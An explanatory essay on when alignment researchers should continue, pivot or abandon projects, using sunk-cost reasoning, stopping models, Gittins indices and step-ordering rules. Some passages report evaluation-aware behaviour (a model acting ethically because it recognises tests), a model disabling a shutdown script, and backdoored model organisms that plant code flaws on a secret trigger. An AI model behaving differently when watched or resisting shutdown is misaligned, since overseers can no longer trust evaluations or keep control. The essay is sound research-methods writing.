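# Deciding when to continue, pivot or abandon an alignment research project

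## What the decision involves and why it is hard in alignment

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. It includes training methods, tests for dangerous behaviour, mathematical theory and interpretability (trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations). Much of the work concerns future systems more capable than any in use today.

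Before releasing its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AI company Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains its change of strategy, this happened because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass, not because it had become safe. Anthropic's researchers used a technique called steering to subtract a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies its recognition of a test. Misaligned behaviour then returned at a rate of roughly 8%.

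### Projects and research directions

A project is a bounded piece of research with a question, a method and an expected output. It usually lasts between a few weeks and a year. The people running a project can continue it unchanged. They can pivot, which means changing the question, the method or the goal while keeping some of the people, tools or findings. Or they can abandon it and work on something else.

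A research direction is a family of projects that share an approach and a hope for what it will achieve. Changing course within a project is routine. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the Google DeepMind team, wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that ran through all of its training data, without altering the data. They kept this goal while going through several unsuccessful methods and more than one dataset. The method that eventually worked was to remove the parts of the model's internal activity that carried the unwanted concept.

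Dropping a research direction is a larger step than dropping a single project and needs a different argument. A direction can become a lower priority without having failed. For example, Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts. It still thought the tool was useful, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

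One failed project is weak evidence against a research direction, since the fault may lie in that project's data or execution. But a team can excuse each failure separately (the model was too small, the dataset was noisy) until no result could count against the direction.

### Staying too long and leaving too early

A team that stays too long with a poor project loses months it could have spent on a better one. This loss is fairly easy to see afterwards, because the team knows how much time it spent and how little it found. If a team leaves a good project too early, it loses the result it would have had, but it has no evidence of this unless somebody else later makes the idea work.

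Denrell and March (2001) named the underlying mechanism the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. People avoid options they think are bad, so they seldom discover that they have underrated one, whereas they discover overrated options by returning to them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect persists even if people only cut back on a disappointing option instead of avoiding it altogether.

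In his worked example, an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if those two payoffs average above zero and only one more if they don't. A starting average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten new samples dilute it, while a starting average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 because it is diluted by just one. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of them finish with a negative view of a neutral option.

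For k initial samples, h further samples after a good start and l after a bad one, with the dividing line at zero, the expected error is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The error grows in proportion to σ, so the noisier the early results, the more harshly the average learner ends up judging the option. Careful reasoning does not remove the problem entirely. Denrell finds that learners who update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, are right on average, yet when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, most of them still end up too pessimistic.

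Stopping early can still make sense. Cutting back on poor options saves effort, and Denrell regards it as often necessary, even though it contributes to the bias. Also, learners in the model know only what they have sampled themselves, whereas researchers can read one another's papers, and a second group may revive what the first one dropped. But a small field with few groups per topic cannot count on that.

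Researchers who abandon a project early may miss a result, as a project at Anthropic suggests. Christina Lu and colleagues began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to that character. Google DeepMind, whose own team tries to get a good signal within two weeks, concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu's group had insisted on objective tasks from the beginning. This is only one case, known because it succeeded, and nobody has published how often similar months of work without a clear goal produced nothing.

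People disagree about whether projects are more often abandoned too early or continued too long. In *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the community had come to praise quitting too readily, since a project with a 20% chance of transformative success will usually look like a failure in its early stages. A commenter with experience of AIM, an organisation that starts new charities, replied that founders still keep weak projects going too long. Given six two-year-old charities, the commenter would expect far more impact if the bottom two closed and their staff and money moved to the top two. That would close about a third of charities, roughly double AIM's actual rate. Both are opinions about charities, and neither contributor had data on what the closed projects would have achieved.

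### Why only future costs and benefits count

The commenter's reasoning rests on a comparison with the next best use of the same people, and it can be put as a rule. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds from here, V the value of success, T the time still needed and r the value that the same people would produce per month elsewhere. Continuing is the better choice when

pV > rT.

The months already spent on a project are a sunk cost. No choice can recover them, so they count neither for nor against continuing. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer state the principle that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions."

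The rule sometimes favours continuing. Suppose a researcher has spent five months on a six-month project that has a 30% chance of producing a result worth ten months of ordinary work. The expected value of finishing is three months' work, and finishing takes one more month, so the researcher should finish, even though on these numbers the project was never worth six months. If a new obstacle raises the remaining time to four months, the researcher should stop. The five months already spent don't affect either decision.

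In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody offers a useful test for whether past spending is affecting a choice. He says a person honours sunk costs when they choose one option but would have chosen the other if the costs had not been sunk and everything else were the same. For example, someone who goes to the opera because the ticket cost $100, but would have stayed at home if they had found the ticket in the street, is honouring a sunk cost. A researcher can similarly ask whether they would take on their project if a colleague handed it over today, with its code, data and results.

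The code, data and results belong in that question because they are assets, as are skills, tools, reputation and reusable findings. All of these came from past effort, but the rule should include them because they have future value. Their effect on the decision depends on where they can be used. Software that serves only the present project lowers T, which is a reason to continue, while a skill that carries over to other work raises r, which is a reason to leave. Google DeepMind reports that the skills and tools of interpretability researchers transferred well to safety problems outside their old specialism, so its own pivot lost less than the years invested might suggest.

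McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that considering past spending is rational in a broad range of situations, because the spending carries information, affects reputation or has used up limited money and time. For example, a researcher who has spent most of a grant cannot start a second large project with the remainder, so the realistic alternative to continuing is a smaller project. In *Mnemonomics* (2011), Baliga and Ely write that the textbook principle of ignoring sunk costs holds for rational agents "unhindered by limits on information processing". Someone who no longer remembers why a project looked promising may reasonably treat the size of the original commitment as a clue, although written notes would be a better one.

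Reputation is the exception most open to abuse. Doody argues that because people depend on others' willingness to work with them, it can be reasonable to want a life story without obvious blunders, and finishing what one started sometimes protects that story. This may well justify an individual's choice to continue, but it gives a funder or the field no reason to think the project will work. A researcher who continues for the sake of reputation should at least not mistake that motive for confidence in the method.

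### Why the judgement is hard in alignment

The rule is easy to write down. In alignment, nearly every quantity in it is difficult to estimate.

V, the value of success, is hard to estimate because the systems that alignment researchers worry about most do not yet exist, and Google DeepMind expects them to differ from today's in many ways. A method's success at controlling a present-day model is useful evidence about later ones, but nobody can yet test the method on those systems. Researchers also disagree about what would help. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critic's postmortem, argues that most researchers choose problems because they are easy and neglect the likely bottlenecks to human survival. *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls the entire current approach to AI a dead end for alignment. Google DeepMind is sceptical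 of long-term bets without feedback along the way. A project can therefore meet every target its team set and still look worthless to a serious critic.

The chance of success, p, is hard to update because many methods have no ground truth to check them against. A program that recognises cats can be tested on labelled photographs, but no one has a labelled list of a language model's real goals. The reassuring number in the Sonnet 4.5 tests meant very little, and alarming results can mislead too. In one Google DeepMind investigation, the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it could not both finish its assigned problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence,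 the model always complied. A team that took the original behaviour at face value could have spent months looking for a survival drive.

Researchers can create a ground truth by training a model to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal. They call such a model a model organism, and they test whether a method can find the fault. A planted fault may differ from one that arises by itself, so Google DeepMind wants a more convincing justification for projects that rely on model organisms.

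The models also change every few months, which can alter every term in the rule during a project. The same Google DeepMind document that describes the work on Gemini 2.5 Pro also discusses its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. New models can make old techniques obsolete. Most existing interpretability methods, for example, work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act through software tools. New models can also make a hopeless question answerable, because they show behaviours, such as test recognition, that earlier models hardly showed. When today's models offer only very limited ways to study a problem, the team usually advises waiting. Stopping in that case only postpones the work, and a project that failed on last year's model may be worth revisiting.

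### The working vocabulary

Researchers have developed several ways to make the decision depend less on mood. An invented project can show how they fit together. Two researchers want to catch future AI systems that deliberately plant flaws in the code they write. They have no such system, so they train a current model to plant a flaw whenever a secret cue appears, then try to identify the flawed programs using the model's internal activity.

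This is their *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. Google DeepMind judges a proxy task by whether success would change the researchers' minds about that progress. Its example of a bad one is a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", and misses strategic deception.

The *baseline* is a simple or standard method that the new one must beat to be worth using. Here, a second model just reads each program and flags anything suspicious. This catches 72% of the flawed programs.

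The pair give themselves six weeks, ending on 30 June. This is a *time-box*, a period of work that has a fixed length and ends in a decision. They also write down that they will stop unless, by that date, their detector catches at least 80% of the flawed programs with no more false alarms than the baseline. This is a *kill criterion*, a result or date, fixed in advance, at which a project stops unless a stated condition is met. Unlike a time-box alone, it settles part of the decision before the period ends. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about quitting, advises people to set kill criteria before the emotions of the moment can sway them. The best criteria contain "both a state and a date", according to the summary by the podcast Coaching for Leaders.

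On 30 June the detector catches 71%. This is a *null result*, a finding that an expected effect or advantage did not appear. The researchers end the project, as their own criterion requires. They may still pivot, for instance by keeping the flawed programs as a test set for another method. They have not shown that the model's internal activity holds no useful signal, since a bug or poor tuning could produce the same number. This outcome is not unusual. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, lists inconclusive experiments and "beautiful methods that lose to dumb baselines" among the normal events of research.

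### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help people make this decision well. Mathematical models of stopping can identify the best policy under stated assumptions, but someone must still supply the probabilities. Experiments on sunk costs can show that past spending changes people's choices, though usually in settings far simpler than a research lab. Records of how scientists and companies drop or switch projects cover real careers and real money, but people who switch differ from people who stay, so the switch may not be what caused any difference in their later success.

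Technical checks address a narrower question, whether a disappointing number reflects the idea or its execution, and can often answer it within a single project. Working researchers base their rules on long experience, which few of them have tested systematically. Case reports and postmortems, in which people explain why their own project ended, give the most detailed reasons. But people usually write them after they know the outcome, and they cannot report what would have happened had they chosen differently.

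## Mathematical models of when to stop

The rule pV > rT treats the chance of success as fixed, but during a real project it changes, often because another month has passed without the hoped-for result. Economists and mathematicians have worked out the best policy for several simplified versions of this situation. Their models are easiest to apply if effort and results are both valued in months of ordinary work, meaning whatever the same people would otherwise be doing. A month of effort on the project then counts as 1.

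### Waiting for a breakthrough

Suppose a team thinks its approach has a 50% chance of being workable. If the approach is workable, each month of effort has a 20% chance of producing the result, which would be worth 20 months of ordinary work. If it isn't, no amount of effort will produce the result. The team sees no partial progress, so it can tell the two cases apart only by trying.

A dead end always produces an empty month, whereas a workable approach does so 80% of the time. Each empty month is therefore mild evidence of a dead end. Let p be the team's belief that the approach is workable and λ the monthly chance of success if it is. After an empty month, Bayes' rule turns p into

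p(1 − λ) / (1 − λp).

Another month's work produces the result with probability pλ. With V as the value of success and c as the monthly cost, the team should continue while

pλV > c.

In this example the team should continue while p is above 0.25.

| Empty months so far | Belief that the approach is workable | Expected gain from one more month, which costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
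| 2 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.25 (just under) | 0.99 |

The team should stop after five empty months. It can calculate this date before starting and adopt it as a kill criterion. Looking one month ahead is enough here because the belief keeps falling until a success arrives. If the next month isn't worth its cost, no later month will be either. For a starting belief p₀, the number of months is

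ln[(λV/c − 1) · p₀/(1 − p₀)] / [−ln(1 − λ)],

rounded up.

A slower project might have a 10% chance of success a month and a payoff of 40. The product λV is the same, so the team should again stop when its belief falls below 0.25. But a month without success is weaker evidence against a slow method, so the belief takes eleven months to fall that far. After five months it is still 0.37. A team that gave the slow project the fast project's deadline would abandon it too early, so it needs to estimate how quickly the method would produce results if it were sound.

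The stopping date depends on the payoff V through a logarithm, so a higher payoff extends it less than proportionally. In the fast project, raising the payoff from 20 to 40 moves the date from five months to nine, and raising it from 20 to 2,000 moves the date only to 27 months. A researcher who thinks success would be enormously valuable therefore has a reason to persist for longer, but not indefinitely.

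Under the five-month rule, the team abandons about a third of workable approaches (0.8⁵ is 0.33). It accepts these losses because finding the remaining successes would take more work than they are worth. Stopping slightly early or late makes little difference. The expected net value is 2.5 months' work when the team stops after five months, and about 2.2 when it stops after three or eight. Longer overruns matter more, because the expected net value falls to 1.0 at twelve months and is negative by fifteen.

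The calculation is more sensitive to what V includes. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses a model in which a breakthrough also reveals that the method will keep producing results. Suppose further results worth 20 each would arrive at the same 20% monthly rate. The method would then yield 4 a month on average, 3 more than ordinary work. If the team discounts future value at 5% a month, that surplus is worth 60, which raises V from 20 to 80. The team should now persist until its belief falls to about 6%, which takes thirteen months instead of five.

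Keller and colleagues mainly studied several teams that can see one another's results. With five teams, a breakthrough by any of them would give all five the surplus of 60. Together they should continue until the belief falls below 1.6%. But each team would rather let the others search, and in the model's symmetric equilibrium they all stop at 6%, where a lone team would stop. The field as a whole can therefore give up too early even when every team makes a sensible decision for itself.

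The starting belief of 50% looks like the weakest input, since few researchers could defend such a number. It strongly affects the stopping time in the fast project, where the team should stop after two months if it starts at 30% and after nine if it starts at 70%. But in *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* (INSEAD Knowledge), Ilia Tsetlin, Kevin McCardle and Robert Winkler summarise their own model and report that the best stopping time hardly depends on the probability of success as long as this is below about 50%. They say a researcher needs to know instead how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly successful ones usually finish.

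The two results differ because they assume different alternatives to continuing. In the five-month example, the team can always return to ordinary work worth 1 a month. In the model by Tsetlin and his colleagues, the researcher leaves one speculative project to look for another. If such projects rarely work, the replacement is as doubtful as the original, so the low odds largely cancel out of the comparison.

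Suppose finding a new idea takes a month and a workable idea succeeds after five months on average. To get the most successes per year, a team should give each idea up to about 3.0 months if one idea in ten is workable, and 3.9 months if half are. If finding an idea takes three months and one in ten is workable, the limit rises to about 4.8 months. A researcher with a long list of untried ideas should therefore drop the current one sooner.

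### Choosing which project to try first

A team often has several possible methods for one purpose and will use only the best. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this problem by treating each method as a closed box. Opening a box costs a known amount c and reveals a payoff X. The searcher knows the odds for each box, opens boxes one at a time, and keeps only the best payoff found. The payoffs are independent, so the contents of one box give no information about another.

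Weitzman gives every box a reservation value z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on a payoff of z that the searcher already has. A searcher whose best payoff so far is exactly z is indifferent between opening the box and stopping. The best policy is to open the box with the highest z first, and to stop once the best payoff so far exceeds the z of every box still closed.

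Suppose a team has two methods that each cost 1 to try. One has a 20% chance of a payoff of 10, and the other has a 50% chance of a payoff of 6. For a project that costs c and either pays R with probability q or pays nothing, the equation for the reservation value simplifies to z = R − c/q, provided the expected profit is positive. The reservation values are therefore 5 for the riskier method and 4 for the safer one. The team should try the riskier method first, even though its expected profit is 1 and the safer method's is 2.

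Comparing the average payoffs of both orders confirms this. The team earns 2.6 on average if it starts with the long shot and tries the safer method only after a failure, and 2.5 in the reverse order. If the long shot yields 10, the team does not need a second attempt, and if it fails, the team can still try the safer method. The size of a disappointing payoff does not affect z, because the searcher would not keep it.

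In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product. The first is cheaper and faster to develop, has a higher average payoff and carries less risk. Alone, the first is worth 55.5 and the second 19.7. The company should still start with the second, which has a 20% chance of a very large saving, because starting with it is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first.

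The benefit of the right order is tiny in both examples, but it can be larger. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a tutorial on this family of methods, discusses the alternative of always trying the project that would add most if it were the last one. This loses 0.1 out of 11.4 in the tutorial's example, but the tutorial also cites cases where the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Starting with the long shot makes sense only if the team can make a second attempt. If a three-month fellowship leaves time for only one project, the safer method is better, as Weitzman notes for his two technologies. The rule also doesn't apply when results add up. Two studies of unrelated questions are both useful if both succeed, so the researcher should compare their expected value per month.

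### Bandits and the bonus for uncertainty

In Weitzman's model, a searcher learns what a project is worth from a single inspection. A research direction usually produces results over many months, and each result also changes the researcher's view of it. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can play the machine with the best record or try another that might be better.

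The mathematician John Gittins found the optimal policy for the standard version, in which future payoffs are discounted by a constant factor each period. The policy is to calculate a number for each option, now called the Gittins index, and always pick the option with the highest index. The index is the guaranteed payoff that would be as attractive as the uncertain option, given that one can leave the uncertain option at any time. Scully and Terenin show that Weitzman's reservation value is a special case of this index.

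Suppose a new direction has a 20% chance of yielding 1 every month and an 80% chance of yielding nothing, and a month's work reveals which. Each month there is also a 10% chance that funding ends, so next month's payoff counts for 90% of this month's. With q as the chance that the direction is good and γ as the discount factor, the index is

q / [1 − γ(1 − q)] = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

The direction yields only 0.2 a month on average, but it is worth trying even if the researcher already has one that reliably yields 0.7, because a bad result loses only a month and the benefit of a good one continues for as long as the funding does. The break-even point is a reliable yield of 0.71, and the gap between that and the 0.2 average is a bonus for uncertainty.

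This bonus depends on having time to use what one learns. With a discount factor of 0.5, as for someone whose job may well end next month, the index falls to 0.33. The bonus also depends on feedback. If the work never revealed whether the direction was good, the direction would be worth only its average of 0.2. The model therefore supports Google DeepMind's scepticism about long-term bets that give no feedback along the way.

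Calculating a Gittins index requires prior odds. Upper-confidence rules avoid this by adding a bonus to each option's record so far. Zhuo, in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, a study of protein laboratories as bandits, sets out a common version called UCB1. Each option's score is

average payoff + √(2 ln N / J),

where J is the number of times one has tried that option and N is the number of trials of all options together. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After 20 trials, an option with an average of 0.6 over 16 attempts scores 1.21. One with an average of 0.4 over four attempts scores 1.62, so it gets the next trial.

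The bonus of a neglected option slowly rises as N grows, so the learner eventually returns to it, which works against the hot stove effect. But the formula suits settings with many trials that each take little effort. In the example, the bonus after four attempts is 1.22, larger than the whole range of possible payoffs. A researcher who will try perhaps a dozen directions in a career would, under this formula, have to try every option several times.

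### Real options and the value of a pilot

A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later. Economists use the term real option for a similar kind of investment, in which a small payment now allows a better-informed decision about a larger one later.

Consider a ten-month project with a 20% chance of a payoff of 30. If a funder commits to all ten months at once, the expected value is 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4. Now suppose the first month is a pilot that reveals whether the project will succeed. The team spends the other nine months only if the answer is yes, so the value is

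−1 + 0.2 × (30 − 9) = 3.2.

The odds, the payoff and the total length are unchanged. The project is worth starting because in four cases out of five the team now loses one month instead of ten. A pilot that took four of the ten months would still be worth running, and at five months the team would break even.

Real pilots make mistakes. Suppose this one gives a positive result for 90% of projects that would succeed and for 20% of those that would fail. Positive results then come up 34% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), and just over half of them are correct. The value falls to

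−1 + 0.18 × 30 − 0.34 × 9 = 1.34.

The pilot remains worthwhile until its false-alarm rate reaches about 39%. If it detected only 60% of good projects, with false alarms still at 20%, its value would drop to 0.08. A pilot that misses many good projects, such as a rushed experiment with an untuned method, can lose nearly all of the advantage.

These figures hold only if the team stops after a bad result. If it continues half the time anyway, even the perfect pilot is worth −0.4 instead of 3.2. A pilot's benefit comes entirely from the months of work the team avoids by stopping, so it is of little use to a team that has already decided to continue.

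Sometimes it is better to skip the pilot. If the pilot takes a separate month and adds nothing to the main project, it saves ten months only when it correctly stops a failure. Even a perfect pilot then saves time on average only if the project's chance of success is below 90%. Allowing people to skip inspection also complicates the choice among several projects. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that both the order of inspection and the stopping rule can then differ from Weitzman's.

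Weitzman's model excludes projects that a team can abandon halfway, but later work has filled much of that gap. Scully and Terenin describe a box that opens in two stages, the first revealing partial information and the second the payoff. The index policy is still optimal for independent projects of this kind. Their method gives the ten-month project an index of −4 without a pilot, 16 with the perfect pilot and about 7.4 with the imperfect one. A team that already had a method worth 10 should therefore start the project if it could run the perfect pilot, but not if it had only the imperfect one.

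Pilots resolve technical uncertainty, or whether the idea works. *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, a paper on corporate research and development, distinguishes this from economic uncertainty, or what the invention would be worth. An alignment team is similarly uncertain whether its result will matter for later models. A pilot on today's model may reveal little about that, but the team might learn a good deal by waiting for the next model.

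### When the assumptions fail

All four models require estimates of probabilities and payoffs. A team can try several sets of guesses and see whether the answer changes. In the fast project, starting beliefs of 30% and 70% gave deadlines of two and nine months. A team with that much doubt shouldn't treat five months as a precise deadline, but it can still conclude that two years would be too long if the payoff is anywhere near 20. Weitzman's rule can be used even with some uncertainty about the odds. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) proved that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of rules by which a searcher might learn the odds while searching.

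Independence is a harder assumption to defend, because projects in the same research direction usually share a premise. Suppose two methods can work only if a model's internal activity contains a readable trace of deception, which the team thinks is 50% likely. If the trace exists, each method has a 60% chance of finding it. When the first method fails, the team's probability that the trace exists falls from 50% to 29%, and the second method's chance of success falls from 30% to 17%. After two failures, the probability that the trace exists is 14%. One failure doesn't settle whether the direction can work, but a team that accepts these numbers has to count each failure as evidence against the direction as well as the method.

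If the projects are rivals, failure in one instead raises belief in the other. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) studies a researcher who knows that exactly one of two projects can succeed, such as proving a conjecture or finding a counterexample. If the two start out equally likely and a viable project has a 20% chance of success each month, three months without success on the first raise belief in the second from 50% to 66%. In the model, the researcher does not switch projects. A patient researcher, or one with low costs, adds the second project and keeps the first, while an impatient one with high costs eventually gives up both.

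*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) goes further, with a model in which failures make the searcher more optimistic about the remaining projects, so the best policy may be never to stop. How a failure should affect the next decision therefore depends on why the project failed, which none of these models can determine.

Index policies are also no longer proven optimal when options are correlated, though they can still work well in practice. Scully and Terenin report tests on the related problem of finding the best setting of a function that has correlated values and takes a lot of resources to evaluate. An index policy matched or beat most of the alternatives. The tests used standard benchmark functions, so they support the general idea of comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one more than they support any particular number a research team might calculate.

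Changing projects usually carries a penalty too, such as weeks spent learning new tools. The standard bandit model leaves this out. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, found that the index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when every switch carries a penalty, though they note that Weitzman's rule can handle a penalty that applies only the first time an option is used. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* develops a later approach that gives each project two values, one for continuing it and one for switching to it, with the value for continuing always at least as high.

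Because switching projects takes time, a researcher should stay with one that is only slightly worse than the alternative. If switching takes two months with no output, and the new project then produces 20% more per month than the old one, making up the lost work takes ten months. Switching time is a legitimate reason to continue, unlike a sunk cost.

The Gittins index assumes that an option doesn't change while nobody works on it. In what mathematicians call a restless bandit problem, unused options do change. Alignment research is such a problem because new models arrive whether or not a given project continues. For example, a project with a 30% chance of a result worth 20 months' work has an expected value of six months' work. It isn't worth starting if it would take eight months, but it would be if a new model cut that to four. A team that shelves a project can note what would have to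 change to make it worthwhile and reconsider if that happens.

Delay can also reduce a project's payoff. If the fast project's payoff shrinks by 10% a month because newer models are making its question obsolete, the team should stop after three months instead of five. Much of the real-options literature leaves this out. According to *Now Or Never*, published solutions that ignore the timing of payoffs usually consist of one critical level for the expected cost of finishing. If the payoff shrinks with time, a single fixed level is not enough, and the team has to recalculate as it goes.

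Whether to continue also depends on what other researchers do. A run of failures can make a project less likely to work, but it can also drive away competitors, so that anyone who continues is less likely to be overtaken. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) give the example of Didier Queloz, who began a PhD in 1992 and chose to look for planets outside the solar system after a decade of searching had found nothing and many competitors had left. Queloz and Michel Mayor went on to find one and shared in the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics, although one famous success cannot show that the odds were good in 1992.

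## Ordering the steps so that failure shows early

A team can often choose which part of a project to attempt first. The order matters if every part must succeed for the project to succeed, because one failure then wastes the work already done on the others. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with the parts that give the most information per unit of time.

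Steinhardt used to begin with the easiest part, which felt like a good warm-up. He often finished all the easy parts, then hit an obstacle in the hard one that forced him to scrap the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while making sure an algorithm had the right statistical properties, then realise it was too inflexible for realistic use.

A short task of an unfamiliar kind should come before a long calculation of a familiar kind, because the short task may end the project before the team has spent much time on it, while the calculation is slow but fairly safe. Starting with the hardest part isn't reliably better, since a "hard" part may be slow, likely to fail, or both.

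### Two rules for choosing the order

In Steinhardt's main example, an easy step takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard step takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Suppose the researcher learns whether a step has failed only after finishing it. If the easy step comes first, there is a 10% chance of saving the hard step's 240 minutes, an expected saving of 24 minutes. If the hard step comes first, there is a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, an expected saving of 18 minutes, so the easy step should go first. The hard step should go first if it took only two hours, or if the easy step had a 95% chance of success.

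Steinhardt considers this calculation intractable for longer projects, because ten steps can come in more than 3.6 million orders. In fact there is no need to compare them all. Let p be a step's chance of success and T the time it takes, and consider two neighbouring steps, A and B. Swapping them makes no difference to the steps before them. It makes no difference to the later steps either, because the team reaches those only if both A and B succeed. The expected time spent on the pair is T_A + p_A·T_B if A comes first and T_B + p_B·T_A if B does. A should therefore go first when

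(1 − p_A) / T_A > (1 − p_B) / T_B.

If an order doesn't run from the highest ratio to the lowest, some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the expected time. Repeated swaps lead to the sorted order, so that order is best. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits this rule to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who each found it independently.

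Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, which a mathematician can attempt in any order. Lemma A is a routine calculation that takes 6 days and has a 90% chance of success. Lemma B takes 2 days and has a 60% chance, and lemma C takes 8 days and has a 40% chance.

| Order | Principle | Expected days of work |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | Highest (1 − p)/T first | 8.2 |
| B, A, C | Quickest first | 9.9 |
| C, B, A | Likeliest to fail first | 10.2 |
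| A, B, C | Likeliest to succeed first | 12.1 |

All three lemmas succeed 21.6% of the time in any order, and a complete proof takes 16 days. The order affects only how much work the failures waste, but that can determine whether the project is worth starting. If the theorem is worth 45 days of ordinary work, the expected value of trying is 9.7 days, and the attempt is worthwhile only in the order B, C, A.

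*Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) tests the ratio rule on computer systems that discard items in stages, which is mathematically the same problem. In simulations of 500 random sets of 50 stages, neither starting with the quickest stages nor starting with those most likely to reject an item ever beat the rule. Starting with the quickest was consistently worse than the rule, but its results were fairly stable, whereas starting with the likeliest to reject occasionally took far longer. A researcher who can estimate times but not probabilities may therefore do better to start with the quickest steps than with those that seem most likely to fail.

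Steinhardt's second method assumes that failure can show at any moment, with the same chance in every minute of a step. The failure rate is then

−ln(p) / T,

and the step with the highest rate goes first. The rates in his example are 0.0035 per minute for the easy step and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard step now goes first. The margin is small, at 168.5 minutes of expected work against 169.9. The order changes because a researcher whose hard step is going to fail now finds out after about 102 minutes on average, instead of after four hours.

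The swapping argument proves this rule too. In both cases the team divides a step's chance of failure by its average duration, counting attempts that end early. Real steps usually fall between the two assumptions.

If a team has several methods for the same purpose and needs only one to work, the optimal order instead starts with the method that has the highest chance of *success* per unit of time, according to Ünlüyurt's review of this field, *Sequential testing problem* (2025). A project can combine both situations. If one step has two candidate methods that each take two days and have a 50% chance of working, the team can treat them as a single step that takes three days on average and fails 25% of the time.

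### De-risking before executing

Sorting the steps helps little when one has to come before another. A team that wants to train a model on a new dataset must build the dataset first, even if the training is more likely to fail. Steinhardt's solution is de-risking, which means finding out with little effort whether a step is feasible before carrying it out in full. Here the team could download a few thousand examples, read some of them and compute summary statistics. He advises researchers to de-risk every part as far as they can before executing.

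Suppose the dataset takes 10 days and has an 80% chance of success, and the training takes 5 days and has a 40% chance. Building the dataset first, and training only if it succeeds, takes 14 days on average. If a two-day trial on a small sample revealed whether both steps would succeed, the average would fall to 6.8 days, because the team would need the other 15 days only 32% of the time. The trial would save less time if its results were sometimes wrong, and a small sample may not reveal problems that appear only at full scale.

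Deciding when to build tools is harder. A script that automates a repeated task saves more time if the researcher writes it early, but Steinhardt notes that experience with the project often changes what the script needs to do.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study of AI research agents, gives some support to running quick tests early. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. During development, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow from proposal to full training did worse than agents that chose their own steps. The latter ran quick experiments on an idea's untested assumption and committed to full training only if it held. The team did not validate this comparison at full scale, and choosing their own steps may have helped the agents in other ways.

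### Ceilings, baselines and other quick checks

A ceiling is the best result a system could get if one of its parts worked perfectly. Researchers find it by replacing that part with a cheat, such as information the finished system won't have. Suppose the two researchers who were looking for planted flaws in code pivot to a design in which one model picks out suspicious lines and a second judges them. The picker would take weeks to build, but the researchers know where the flaws are, so before building it they can give the judge the right lines themselves. If the judge then catches 75% of the flawed programs, against 72% for their baseline, even a perfect picker would gain only three percentage points, and they should improve the judge or stop.

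Steinhardt warns against cheating on the main source of doubt. If the researchers already trust the judge but doubt that anyone can build the picker, this test won't answer their main question. They should build a rough picker first and cheat on everything else.

A baseline gives a quick lower limit, and comparing it with a ceiling shows how much room there is for improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored every method on a scale where 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant that it matched a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences, so most of the gap remained. The agents later reached 0.97, which left almost no room for improvement on that dataset.

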